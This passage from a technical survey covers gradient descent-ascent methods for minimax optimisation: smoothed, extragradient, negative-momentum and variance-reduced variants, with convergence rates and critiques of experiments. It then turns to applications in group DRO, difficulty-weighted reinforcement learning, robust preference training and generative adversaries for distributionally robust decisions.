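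Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested smoothed GDA on a small convolutional network for MNIST. The loss is not concave in the perturbation, so they built ten candidate perturbations of each image, one aimed at each digit, with 40 ascent steps per candidate. The inner problem was to choose weights on the ten losses. The training loss fell below 0.2 in 5 passes through the data, compared with more than 14 for an earlier double-loop method. Under 40-step attacks of size 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, accuracy was 96.7%, 95.6% and 94.5%, 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points higher than with the earlier method. Under a one-step attack of size 0.4, accuracy was 0.4 points lower than with the earlier method.

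These results are weak evidence for the anchor, because the experiment used p = 0.2 and β = 0.8, while the theorem requires β to be at most 1/36. When x moves steadily, an anchor with β = 0.8 trails it by only a quarter of a step. The anchor's pull then changes each step by at most 5% for any learning rate up to 1, so the algorithm was close to plain GDA, which was not included in the comparison. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, smoothed GDA again converged faster than the double-loop method and reached 82.6% accuracy on clean images and 38.5% under attack.

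A second anchor can do the same for y. In *Universal Gradient Descent Ascent Method for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) subtract a penalty (r/2)‖y − v‖², where v slowly follows y. The method escaped the cycles on four small functions known to trap other algorithms, but no theorem covers those functions. The proven ε⁻⁴ rate requires concavity in y, convexity in x, or a generalised PŁ condition in one of the variables.

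### Solving the inner problem more accurately

When y lags, the direct remedy is to take more ascent steps before each descent step. If f is strongly concave in y, momentum makes these steps more effective. Chen, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *A Homogeneous Second-Order Descent Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex-Strongly Concave Minimax Problems*, use Nesterov's accelerated ascent, which after each step moves y further in the direction it just moved. For κ = 100, by their bound, 139 accelerated steps are enough to reduce the distance to the maximiser to a hundredth of its initial value. Plain ascent with step size 1/ℓ can need 459, even on a quadratic function. Both methods need fewer steps to reach a given accuracy if they start from the previous y, because x has usually moved only a little.

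More ascent steps are not enough for the best rates, because the descent on Φ also needs acceleration. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Minimax Optimization*, get both from nested loops. The outer loop holds an anchor z fixed while an inner solver finds the saddle point of

f(x,y) + ℓ‖x − z‖² − (μ/2)‖y‖²,

and then moves z to the resulting x. The first penalty makes the subproblem strongly convex in x, with a condition number of at most 3. The second makes it strongly concave in y. As explained in the section on convergence, stationarity of Φ requires μ to be of order ε², so the condition number in y is of order ε⁻².

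An accelerated solver needs a number of steps proportional to the square root of the product of the two condition numbers, so each outer round here takes of order 1/ε steps. With about ε⁻² outer rounds, the total is ε⁻³ up to logarithmic factors, compared with ε⁻⁶ for plain GDA. If the goal is stationarity of f, μ can be of order ε, which reduces the total to ε⁻²·⁵.

If f is already strongly concave in y, the same approach takes on the order of √κ ε⁻² gradient evaluations. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *The Complexity of Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization*, avoid an extra factor of log(1/ε) by solving each subproblem to an accuracy relative to its starting error, instead of to one strict tolerance.

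This variant is more complicated to set up, because the user must choose two penalties, an inner solver and a rule for stopping it. With mini-batches, noise also makes it hard to tell when the inner solver has reached its target.

### Correcting rotation

Adding a look-ahead step to GDA makes it converge on f(x,y) = xy, where plain GDA spirals outwards. Extragradient takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and applies them at the original point. From (1, 0) with step size 0.1, plain GDA moves to (1, 0.1), which is further from the solution at (0, 0). Extragradient uses (1, 0.1) as its trial point. The x-gradient there is 0.1 and the y-gradient is 1, so the actual step goes from (1, 0) to (0.99, 0.1), which is closer to the solution.

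For a general starting point and step size η, the update is

new x = (1 − η²)x − ηy,
new y = (1 − η²)y + ηx.

The terms in η alone are the same as in plain GDA, and they rotate the pair around the solution. The terms in η² move it closer, because the gradients at the trial point have already turned slightly towards the solution. Each iteration multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 − η² + η⁴), which is below 1 for every η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1 the factor is 0.995, so 1,000 iterations reduce the distance to 0.7% of its initial value, whereas 1,000 iterations of plain simultaneous GDA increase it 145-fold.

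Optimistic GDA needs one gradient evaluation per iteration, where extragradient needs two. It estimates the look-ahead gradient from the current and previous gradients, replacing gₜ with 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁. On xy with η = 0.1, both methods multiply the distance to the solution by about 0.995 per iteration in the long run, so optimistic GDA needs about half as many gradient evaluations to reach the same accuracy.

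Both look-ahead methods have much better guarantees than plain GDA when f is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y. According to *Near-Optimal Single-Loop Predictor–Corrector Extragradient Method for Strongly Convex–Strongly Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026), plain GDA needs on the order of κxκy iterations, while the look-ahead methods need on the order of max(κx, κy). If both condition numbers are 100, that is on the order of 10,000 iterations versus 100.

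Negative momentum takes back part of the previous move. Ordinary momentum adds a multiple of the last change in x and y to the next one, and with simultaneous updates this fails to converge on xy for every positive multiple. Shugart, Wang and Altschuler (2026), in *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization*, subtract half of the last change instead, with a step size of 1/(5ℓ):

```
x_new = x − η·(gradient of f in x at (x, y)) − ½·(x − x_previous)
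y_new = y + η·(gradient of f in y at (x_new, y)) − ½·(y − y_previous)
```

On xy with η = 0.2, alternating updates with negative momentum shrink the distance from the solution by about 0.6% per iteration. Simultaneous updates with negative momentum diverge on xy for every choice of parameters.

Shugart and colleagues were the first to prove global convergence for negative momentum on general convex-concave functions. After T iterations, the average squared gradient is at most of order 1/T. With strong convexity and concavity, the method needs on the order of κ log(1/ε) iterations, the same as extragradient, whereas simultaneous updates need at least on the order of κ^1.5 log(1/ε). Like optimistic GDA, negative momentum needs no extra gradients, only memory for the previous step.

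The guarantees above require the loss to be convex in x, so they do not cover neural networks. In *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity*, Zhang, Xu and So (2026) handle losses that are nonconvex in x by combining extragradient steps with momentum in y and a moving anchor for x. They update the anchor at every iteration, which shifts the saddle point that x and y are approaching. They prove that each update also lowers the regularised worst-case loss by enough to offset the resulting error.

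The method reaches the optimal ε⁻³ rate for Φ with at most three gradient evaluations per iteration and no inner solver. It needs exact gradients, but *Single-Loop Stochastic Projected Damped Extragradient Methods for Nonconvex–(Strongly) Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) develops versions for noisy gradients, with stationarity guarantees for both f and Φ.

### Reducing gradient noise

Variance reduction corrects an existing gradient estimate instead of starting afresh with each mini-batch. At each step, it computes the gradients of the same examples at the old and new parameters, and adds the difference to the previous estimate:

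new estimate = old estimate + (batch gradient at new point − batch gradient at old point).

Suppose the gradient of example i is x − aᵢ. The difference between its gradients at two successive points is then exactly the change in x, whichever examples are in the batch, so adding this difference to a correct estimate keeps it correct. For most losses the noise cancels only partly, but it cancels well when the steps are small and each example's gradient changes smoothly. The method needs two gradients per sampled example and an accurate initial estimate.

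*Near-Optimal Complexity of Finite-Sum Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Zhou, 2026) combines this estimator with proximal subproblems and carries the estimate over from one subproblem to the next. For a dataset of N examples and a loss that is strongly concave in y, the method needs on the order of N + √N κℓΔ/ε² example gradients, up to logarithmic factors, when κ is at most √N. Zhou also proved a matching lower bound.

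When N = 10,000, κ = 10, ε = 0.1 and ℓΔ = 1, Zhou's method needs 110,000 example gradients, and the best full-gradient methods need about 3.2 million. An earlier variance-reduced form of GDA, whose complexity Ha lists as N + √N κ²ℓ/ε², needs about 1 million. These counts ignore constants and logarithms.

Momentum can reduce noise without a fixed dataset. The algorithm mixes a share of each new gradient into a running estimate, so old errors fade. Ha lists a momentum method by Huang and colleagues that, under the PŁ condition and with noise of order 1, needs on the order of κ⁴ε⁻³ gradient evaluations, compared with κ⁴ε⁻⁴ for plain stochastic GDA. Smoothed GDA needs κ²ε⁻⁴, so the momentum method is faster than it only when ε is below about 1/κ². For κ = 100, that is a gradient smaller than 0.0001, which few training runs need.

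The faster rates require strong concavity or the PŁ condition. Group DRO without a penalty on the weights has neither, so these rates do not apply to it.

### Choosing step sizes without knowing κ

The theoretical step sizes depend on ℓ and μ, which users rarely know. In ordinary minimisation, a line search removes the need for these constants by trying a step and shortening it until the objective falls enough. GDA cannot use f in this way, because the step in x should lower f while the step in y should raise it. A line search on the worst-case loss Φ would work, but each trial would require solving the inner problem.

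Ma, Xiao and Zhang (2026), in *Line-search and Adaptive Step Sizes for Nonconvex-strongly-concave Minimax Optimization*, use a different function:

h(x,y) = f(x,y) + (β/2)‖∇_y f(x,y)‖².

If β > 1/μ, the bound on the gap Φ(x) − f(x,y) from the previous section implies that h(x,y) ≥ Φ(x), with equality when y is the maximiser. Minimising h over x and y together therefore gives the same solutions as the min-max problem, but evaluating h takes only one function value and one y-gradient.

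The earlier example f(x,y) = −x²/2 + xy − 0.05y², which made GDA diverge at equal step sizes, shows how this works. Here μ = 0.1, and with β = 20 the function is

h(x,y) = 4.5x² + 0.05(y − 10x)².

The first term is Φ and the second measures how far y is from its maximiser. Suppose the method starts at (1, 0), where h = 9.5, and both trial steps are 0.5. The ascent step to y = 0.5 lowers h to 9.01, so the line search accepts it. The descent step would then take x to 1.25 and raise h to 14.2. Halving the descent step size four times, to 0.03125, takes x only to 1.016 and gives h = 9.30, which is below the starting value. The ratio of the accepted ascent step size to the accepted descent step size is therefore 16. With an ascent step of 0.5, alternating updates converge on this function at any ratio above 9.5, so 16 is high enough, and the line search reaches it without using κ.

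Ma and colleagues choose the trial step sizes with the Barzilai-Borwein rule, which estimates curvature from the last two points. One version divides the squared length of the change in position by the inner product of the changes in position and gradient. For ax²/2, this gives 1/a, the step size that reaches the minimum in one iteration. The line search compares h with a weighted average of its past values, so that an occasional rise does not force a short step. If μ is unknown, the algorithm starts with a small β and doubles it whenever the ascent direction fails to lower h fast enough. This check uses a Hessian-vector product, which takes about as long to compute as a gradient.

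If the iterates stay bounded, the method is guaranteed to reduce the gradient norm of Φ to order ε in order ε⁻² iterations. The theory assumes exact gradients, an objective with three continuous derivatives, and no constraints on y, so it does not cover mini-batch training or group weights on the simplex.

The experiments fitted a robust nonlinear regression in which an adversary shifts the features of every data point and pays a quadratic penalty. On a real dataset of 16,087 points with 1,076 features, the results were:

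| Method | Iterations | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| GDA with tuned fixed steps | 16,120 | 22,537 |
| GDA with a simple line search | 1,605 | 5,985 |
| L-BFGS-B, a standard minimisation solver, applied to h | 19 | 268 |
| GDA with Barzilai-Borwein steps, μ known | 12 | 49 |
| GDA with Barzilai-Borwein steps, μ unknown | 12 | 125 |

The comparison with fixed steps probably exaggerates the gain. Ma and colleagues tried fixed ascent steps only up to 0.1, but the objective's curvature in y is about 0.012 on this dataset, so a step of 0.1 removes only about 0.12% of the error in y per iteration. The simple line search, which could start from a step of 1, took almost exactly a tenth as many iterations. Barzilai-Borwein steps were still two to five times faster than L-BFGS-B, which is a fairer comparison.

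### Using second derivatives

A stationary point of Φ may be a saddle point or a maximum. Second-order methods use the curvature of Φ to move away from such points. For f strongly concave in y, this curvature is

∇²Φ = ∇²ₓₓf − ∇²ₓᵧf (∇²ᵧᵧf)⁻¹ ∇²ᵧₓf at y = y\*(x).

In the quadratic example above, the second derivative of Φ is −1 − 1/(−0.1) = 9, although f curves downwards in x. Chen and colleagues' method finds a point where the gradient of Φ is of order ε and no direction has downward curvature of more than order √ε. It takes about ε^(−3/2) iterations rather than ε⁻², which at ε = 0.01 means about 1,000 rather than 10,000. But each of its iterations solves the inner problem accurately and computes an eigenvector. An approximate version needs about ε^(−7/4) Hessian-vector products in total.

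### Evidence and costs compared

Taking several ascent steps per descent step is the only one of these variants routinely used for deep networks, as part of standard adversarial training. Smoothed GDA was tested on the small MNIST network and the CIFAR-10 classifier. Shugart and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which negative momentum helped train generative adversarial networks. Chen and colleagues tested their second-order method on synthetic problems and adversarial training. The tests of doubly smoothed GDA and line search described above used only small functions and regression. The main argument for nested loops, the moving-anchor extragradient method and Zhou's estimator is their proven convergence rates. None of these experiments involved a network on the scale of a modern language model.

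In the table, one gradient evaluation means one gradient in x and one in y. The evaluation counts omit constants and logarithmic factors and refer to stationarity of Φ unless stated otherwise.

| Variant | Setting | Guarantee | Gradients per step | New hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed GDA | Concave in y | ε⁻⁴ | 1 | p, β |
| Smoothed GDA | Finite maximum, strict complementarity | ε⁻² for stationarity of f | 1 | p, β |
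| Nested loops | Concave in y | ε⁻³ | Many, in an inner solver | Two penalties, stopping rule |
| Nested loops | Strongly concave in y | √κ ε⁻² | Many, in an inner solver | Penalty on x, stopping rule |
| Extragradient | Strongly convex in x, strongly concave in y | κ log(1/ε) to a saddle point | 2 | None |
| Optimistic GDA | Strongly convex in x, strongly concave in y | κ log(1/ε) to a saddle point | 1 | None |
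| Negative momentum | Strongly convex in x, strongly concave in y | κ log(1/ε) to a saddle point | 1 | Momentum, −½ in the theorem |
| Extragradient with a moving anchor | Concave in y | ε⁻³ | Up to 3 | Two penalties, anchor speed, momentum |
| Variance reduction (Zhou) | Strongly concave in y, N examples, κ ≤ √N | N + √N κε⁻² example gradients | 2 per sampled example | Batch size, proximal penalty |
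| Line search with adaptive steps | Strongly concave and unconstrained in y | ε⁻² | 1, plus evaluations of h | Line-search settings, none needing κ |
| Second-order descent-ascent | Strongly concave in y | ε^(−3/2) steps | Many, plus Hessian-vector products | Inner steps, step radius, eigenvalue shift |

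## Descent-ascent in neural-network training

Most of the uses below guard against one of two kinds of worst case, either a reweighting of known groups of data or a change to the data themselves. When groups are reweighted, the inner problem is linear and easy to solve, so the main difficulty is making robustness carry over to new data. Finding the worst change to the data requires a search by gradient ascent, which may miss it.

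### Group DRO on photographs and sentences

The standard form of group DRO for neural networks comes from Sagawa and colleagues, who built on earlier work with smaller models and text generators. Besides the bird photographs, they used two larger datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the network had to distinguish blond hair from dark hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men, so a network can do well on average by associating blond hair with women. In MultiNLI, the network had to classify the second of two sentences as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. Contradictions in this dataset often contain words such as "never" or "nothing", so a network can rely on those words instead of the meaning.

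Each combination of label and misleading attribute forms a group, which gives four groups for each image dataset and six for MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues started from pretrained networks, ResNet50 for images and BERT for text, and trained them with exponentiated gradient on the group weights. The table gives each network's test accuracy, in percent, on its worst group.

| Dataset and regularisation | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
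|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard regularisation, both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. When all the group losses are close to zero, so is the worst-case loss, and the gradient is close to zero however the groups are weighted. The ascent on q therefore has almost no effect. On CelebA, both networks solved the robust problem almost perfectly on the training data but misclassified most of the blond men in the test data.

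The strong penalty on the squared parameters was 1,000 times the usual one on CelebA and 10,000 times on Waterbirds. A network under this penalty cannot fit every example, so the objective determines which errors it makes. On CelebA, ordinary training classified only 40.4% of the worst group's training examples correctly, compared with 93.4% for group DRO. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so group DRO kept most of this advantage on new photographs. Its average accuracy was lower, at 93.5% compared with 95.8% for ordinary training.

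Regularisation alone lowered the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on both image datasets. Stronger penalties did not help BERT, but stopping after 3 passes through the data instead of 20 did. Waterbirds is a partial exception to the pattern. Group DRO was already 17 points ahead there under standard regularisation, although both networks fitted the training data perfectly.

The convergence theorems in this report concern the worst-case loss on the training data. Test performance also depends on how much each group's loss rises on new data, and the rise is usually largest for small groups. In the Waterbirds model with a strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to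 the loss of a group of 56 images and 0.03 to that of a group of 3,500, so the ascent puts more weight on small groups. The adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, but average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 2.9 points.

### What the ascent adds to fixed weights

A simpler method is to sample all groups equally often and keep those weights fixed. Sagawa and colleagues tuned this method, ordinary training and group DRO over the same penalties and stopping times:

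| Worst-group test accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Equal sampling gives most of the benefit on the image datasets. The remaining differences are only 1.5 to 2 times their standard errors, and group DRO could also use the group-size adjustment there. The MultiNLI result is stronger evidence for the ascent, because group DRO beat equal sampling by 13 points without that adjustment. Equal sampling overemphasised the rare group in MultiNLI, whereas weights that respond to the losses can shift to other groups once a group's loss has fallen.

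Group DRO can tolerate some mistakes in the choice of groups. In another CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO trained with these groups reached 78.9% accuracy in the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when trained with the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training.

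### Gradual weights instead of a hard switch

An earlier algorithm for group DRO found the group with the worst average loss at each iteration and trained on that group. Choosing that group solves the inner problem exactly if the losses are exact, but Sagawa and colleagues found the algorithm unstable in some settings. When two groups have nearly equal losses, noise in the estimates can switch the whole gradient from one group to the other. Exponentiated gradient is much less sensitive to this noise. If two groups have equal weights and one group's loss on a batch is 0.5 higher than the other's, an ascent step size of 0.01 changes the weights only to 0.501 and 0.499.

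Gradual weights also make an existing convergence proof available. For convex losses, the error of the averaged parameters after T single-example steps is at most

2m √(10(R²L² + B² log m)/T),

where m is the number of groups, R bounds the size of x, L bounds the slope of the losses and B bounds their value. With four groups and all three constants equal to 1, guaranteeing an error of 0.01 takes about 15 million steps. The 300 passes through the Waterbirds data in the standard experiment amount to 1.4 million examples. So the bound would guarantee little at this length of training even if the losses were convex, which they are not for ResNet50 or BERT. The case for the algorithm on these networks is experimental.

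### Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems

Language models learn to solve mathematical problems partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the better answers more likely. In January 2026, Panaganti and colleagues used group DRO to decide which problems should count most.

The groups are levels of difficulty, which the algorithm measures during training. For each problem, it records how often at least one of eight answers is correct over a recent window, and it sorts the problems by this rate into bins of width 0.1. A problem changes bin only when its rate crosses a boundary by some margin, so that noise does not move it back and forth. The algorithm then multiplies each problem's contribution to the gradient by the weight of its bin.

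Besides using the moving averages described earlier, this method differs from plain GDA because its bins depend on the model. Changing x therefore changes both the losses and the membership of the groups. The standard theorems assume a fixed function f(x,q), so they don't apply here. However, Panaganti and colleagues prove a guarantee on how well the weights perform over a run for an entropy-regularised version of the objective.

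The loss also differs from the error rate. The training method rescales the rewards for the answers to each problem so that they average zero. At the first update after the model writes its answers, the reward part of the loss averages zero for easy and hard problems alike, and by the paper's definition only a penalty for moving away from the initial model remains. The bin with the highest loss may therefore not be the one where the model fails most often. Late in training, the largest weights were on intermediate bins, so the method acted more like a curriculum that changes with the model than strict protection of the hardest group.

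Panaganti and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on about 14,100 problems and measured how often at least one of eight answers was correct:

| Model size | Gain from reweighting problems | Gain from reallocating answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| 4 billion parameters | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | 9.0% | 9.2% |

The gains are relative, so 10% would take a model from 50% to 55%. The last column covers a separate method, in which the model writes more answers to problems with noisy gradients while the average number of answers stays fixed. A multiplier enforces this compute budget. If the noise variance with n answers is v/n, the best n is proportional to √v, so a problem with four times the v should get twice as many answers.

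Reallocating answers helped about as much as reweighting problems, although it is meant to reduce noise rather than protect the worst group. The main results are also averages over mathematical benchmarks. These results are good evidence that adapting training to difficulty helps, but weaker evidence that the worst-case objective does.

### Preference training with three adversaries

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers in which people prefer one to the other. A margin M measures how much more strongly the model favours the preferred answer than a reference model does, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−M)). *TPO* (Jian and Yang, October 2026) makes DPO robust to changes in the labels, the prompts and the mix of groups, treating each differently.

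The label adversary may assign a probability of up to ρ to the opposite preference. Reversing a label raises the loss by the margin M, so when M is positive the worst-case loss is log(1 + e^(−M)) + ρM, which can be computed without gradient ascent. Ordinary DPO can always lower its loss by increasing the margin, but the robust loss is lowest at M = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 4.6 for ρ = 0.01 and 2.9 for ρ = 0.05, so training no longer pushes the model towards extreme confidence.

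For each batch, the algorithm starts the prompt perturbations at zero and takes several ascent steps on the embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. It subtracts a penalty with a fixed multiplier and projects each perturbation onto a ball. It then updates the group weights by exponentiated gradient, using the losses on the perturbed prompts, and keeps the weights close to the groups' shares of the training data. Finally, it takes one descent step on the language model. Plain GDA would instead take one ascent step on a single y and carry that y over to the next iteration.

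Jian and Yang tested the parts separately on preferences about emotional text. These are the worst-group accuracies of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters:

| Method | Group mix changed (%) | Groups, prompts and preferences changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 76.2 | 76.4 |
| Group weights only | 76.8 | 76.1 |
| Label adversary only | 78.0 | 76.1 |
| Prompt perturbations only | 80.4 | 79.7 |
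| All three | 81.7 | 79.9 |

Most of the improvement came from the prompt perturbations, even when only the group mix changed. Group weights alone made almost no difference, and the same was true for a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters. The choice of groups may be one reason. Sagawa and colleagues built their groups around a known misleading cue, whereas Jian and Yang automatically formed six clusters of similar prompts and answers, and the model may not do badly on any particular cluster.

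The method did not harm general abilities much. On a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters, the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 75.4 with DPO to 79.6 at the best setting. Scores on the five other benchmarks changed by less than 1.5 points at that setting.

Their theorem shows that, for a simplified class of models, the exact minimiser on the training data approaches the ideal one at a rate of n^(−1/4), up to logarithms, where n is the size of the smallest group. Halving the error bound therefore takes about 16 times as much data from that group. The theorem does not show that the three-stage algorithm finds the minimiser.

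### Adversarial perturbation of inputs

When each image has its own permitted perturbation, training alternates in the same way. For each batch, the algorithm takes several ascent steps on new perturbations, then a descent step on the network using the perturbed images.

Implementations often use only the sign of each gradient entry, which moves every pixel by the same amount. For the linear prediction in the section on duality, one such step gives the exact worst case. A deep network's gradient changes with δ, so one step can give a poor approximation.

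Perturbing the network's internal representation instead of its input can make the inner maximum exactly solvable. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* considers a form of group DRO that also perturbs each example's final-layer representation. It criticises an earlier method, which took one ascent step on the representation, for approximating the maximum poorly. Since only a linear layer follows, the paper replaces the ascent with a reformulation that is exact for two classes with logistic or hinge loss and gives an upper bound for more than two. But a perturbed representation need not correspond to any real image, so this protects against a different set of changes than perturbing the input does.

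### Pricing the radius and ascending on the inputs

Sinha, Namkoong, Volpi and Duchi combined duality with ascent in 2018. They took the price on movement from the Wasserstein dual, fixed its value, and used ascent to find the worst position for each data point. With a squared-distance cost and observed points ẑᵢ, the training objective is

(1/N) Σ max over z of [ℓ(x,z) − (λ/2)‖z − ẑᵢ‖²].

The algorithm solves this maximisation separately for each point, then updates x using the gradient of the loss at the solutions (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025, *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*).

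The price must outweigh the upward curvature of the loss. If that curvature is at most c and λ is above c, the function in brackets is strongly concave with constant λ − c. At the maximum, the gradient of the loss equals λ times the displacement, so a loss with slope at most L can move a point by no more than L/λ. With c = L = 1 and the loss gradient 1-smooth, the inner condition number is (1 + λ)/(λ − 1):

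| Multiplier λ | Condition number | Largest possible movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 21 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 1.2 | 0.09 |

Protecting against larger movements makes the ascent harder. Below λ = 1, the function being maximised may have several maxima. The curvature of a deep network is usually unknown and can change during training, so a user cannot easily tell whether λ is high enough.

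With a shared penalty λ on movement, rather than a limit on each image, the adversary moves points further where the loss rises faster. If two losses are linear in the data with slopes 0.5 and 2, and λ = 5, the points move by 0.1 and 0.4. The modeller does not choose the average movement directly, and it changes as the network learns, as does the radius implied by a fixed KL penalty.

Sagawa and colleagues note that this uncertainty set is more conservative than the one in group DRO and keeps the training loss from falling to zero. Its robust objective can therefore still influence a network that fits every unperturbed example. On CelebA, group DRO needed stronger regularisation to do this.

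### A generator as the adversary

Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, argue for using a generative model as the adversary. Their reason is that reweighting the data cannot produce new examples, while moving each point freely can produce unrealistic ones. A generative model turns random noise into data, so changing its parameters can produce new examples that still resemble real ones. They keep the adversary close to the data by limiting its error in reconstructing the data. For diffusion models, for example, they limit the usual training loss.

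*Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Li and Jin, July 2026) replaced this limit with a distance between samples. The method starts from a frozen generator that predicts outcomes in the current situation, such as tomorrow's demand for a set of products. A second generator, usually a copy of the first, acts as the adversary. The Sinkhorn divergence s measures how far the adversary's samples lie from those of the frozen generator. It is a transport cost with an entropy term, corrected so that identical sets of samples have a divergence of zero. Computing it requires only samples, so the frozen generator can be a closed system.

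Here x is a decision, such as how much stock to order, and y contains the parameters of the adversarial generator. The objective f(x,y) is the average loss over the adversary's samples. With λ as the price of the radius ρ, the algorithm is:

```
draw M samples from the frozen generator; fix M noise inputs for the adversary
repeat T times:
    λ = λ₀
    repeat K times:
        repeat J times:
            y = y + ηy·(gradient in y of f(x,y) − λ·(s(y) − ρ))
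        λ = max(0, λ + ηλ·(s(y) − ρ))
        record the gradient of f in x at (x, y)
    x = P(x − ηx·average of the K recorded gradients)
return the average of x over the T rounds
```

λ rises if the adversary moves too far, so that the next ascent steps pull the adversary back, and falls if the adversary stays well inside the radius. This update is a descent step on the dual, so λ is minimised along with x. The loop is used instead of a projection because there is no known formula for the nearest permitted generator.

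Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on simulated demand for 20 products, where running out costs about ten times as much as overstocking. In rare situations with occasional surges in demand, the average cost fell from 537.1 to 523.5. The best possible policy cost 514.5, so the excess over that minimum fell by 60%, though the total cost fell by only 2.5%. On real retail data, the average cost fell from 1,230 to 1,203, compared with 1,213 when the adversary could move sampled demands freely within a Wasserstein limit.

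The second test was to plan a robot's path among pedestrians, whose movements came from a published generator called SocialGAN. Each method planned 200 routes:

| Method | Collisions | Near misses | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robustness | 22 | 106 | 200 |
| KL reweighting of samples | 14 | 90 | 200 |
| Free movement of samples | 34 | 72 | 142 |
| Generative adversary | 11 | 55 | 195 |

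Collisions halved, but the numbers are small and the 200 routes come from only 50 scenes. KL reweighting had just three more collisions and reached every goal. The difference in near misses is more convincing. Free movement may have done poorly partly because it used less computation, with 2,700 adversarial steps per route against up to 20,000 for the generative adversary on risky routes. In both tests the descent adjusted a decision, so they do not show how the method would perform when the descent trains a large network.

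### A guarantee that the ordinary decision also meets

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the worst-case loss of the returned decision for losses that are convex in x. They assume that the ascent finds the exact best generator for each multiplier. Most of the error terms shrink as T and K grow, but one does not:

2L√(ρ + ε log M),

where L is the largest slope of the loss in the data and ε is the strength of the entropy term. (The theorem as printed divides this term by √K, but the proof and a remark after the theorem do not.)

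This remaining error makes the bound weak. Zhang and colleagues also show that, for any fixed decision, a permitted generator can change the average loss by at most b = L√(ρ + ε log M), which is half the remaining error. A decision that minimises the ordinary loss therefore has a worst-case loss at most b above its ordinary loss. Its ordinary loss is no higher than the robust optimum's, which is at most b above the robust optimum's worst-case loss. So the ordinary decision is within 2b of the best worst-case loss without any adversarial training, and the theorem guarantees no more than that for the algorithm, even with unlimited computation. Evidence that the algorithm improves on the ordinary decision has to come from the experiments.

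### Moving the data points instead of the generator

The transport-map method that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025 has a stronger guarantee because its ascent acts on the data points. A transport map T assigns a worst-case position T(z) to every data point z. The algorithm updates all these positions and the model x at the same time:

T(z) ← T(z) + ηy[∇ℓ(x, T(z)) − λ(T(z) − z)],

x ← x − ηx · average of ∇ₓℓ(x, T(z)).

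GDA uses the same maximisation as the method of Sinha and colleagues, but it carries the positions over from one iteration to the next, so one ascent step per iteration can be enough. In a regression with 200 points, GDA took 751 iterations and 751 gradient evaluations with respect to the data, while the method with an inner solver took 752 iterations and 1,078 evaluations to reach the same solution.

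Cheng and colleagues prove that GDA, with a step ratio of order κ², takes on the order of κ²ℓ/ε² iterations to reach a point where the gradient of Φ has norm at most ε. The loss may be nonconvex in x, but for each data point the inner problem must satisfy the PŁ condition and have a unique maximiser. For smooth losses, a high λ ensures both conditions; for a lower λ, both must be assumed. The result extends the familiar GDA rate from a vector y to a function T.

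The theorem uses exact averages over the data distribution, so it does not cover mini-batches or the error from a finite dataset. In practice, Cheng and colleagues store a worst-case position for each training point and train a neural network to reproduce these positions. The network can then transform new points, but it is not used in the ascent, so errors in fitting it do not affect x.

The image experiments used 1,000 handwritten digits, each represented by 32 numbers, and 2,000 small photographs, each represented by 256. The gradients in x and T shrank steadily even though the two step sizes were equal, which is far from a ratio of κ². The published results show convergence and generated images, but not whether the classifiers became more accurate on shifted data. Some digits changed towards another class but kept their old labels. If a person would read the new image as a different digit,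 training on the old label teaches the classifier a mistake, so λ is too low for training.

### Guarantees that lapse with a neural generator

When the inner problem optimises the parameters of a neural network that generates the data, instead of choosing positions freely, the loss is generally not concave in those parameters, even if it is concave in the generated data. The set of distributions that one generator can produce is usually not convex either, because a mixture of two of them need not come from any single setting of the parameters. The following table shows how these changes affect the main results.

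| Result | What it relies on | With ascent on a neural generator |
|---|---|---|
| Exact dual for the radius | A free choice of distribution | Fails in general, and the dual may overstate the worst case |
| Gradient of Φ from Danskin's theorem | A true maximiser | Wrong if the ascent stops at a local maximum |
| GDA rates for nonconvex-concave problems | Concavity in y | Do not apply |
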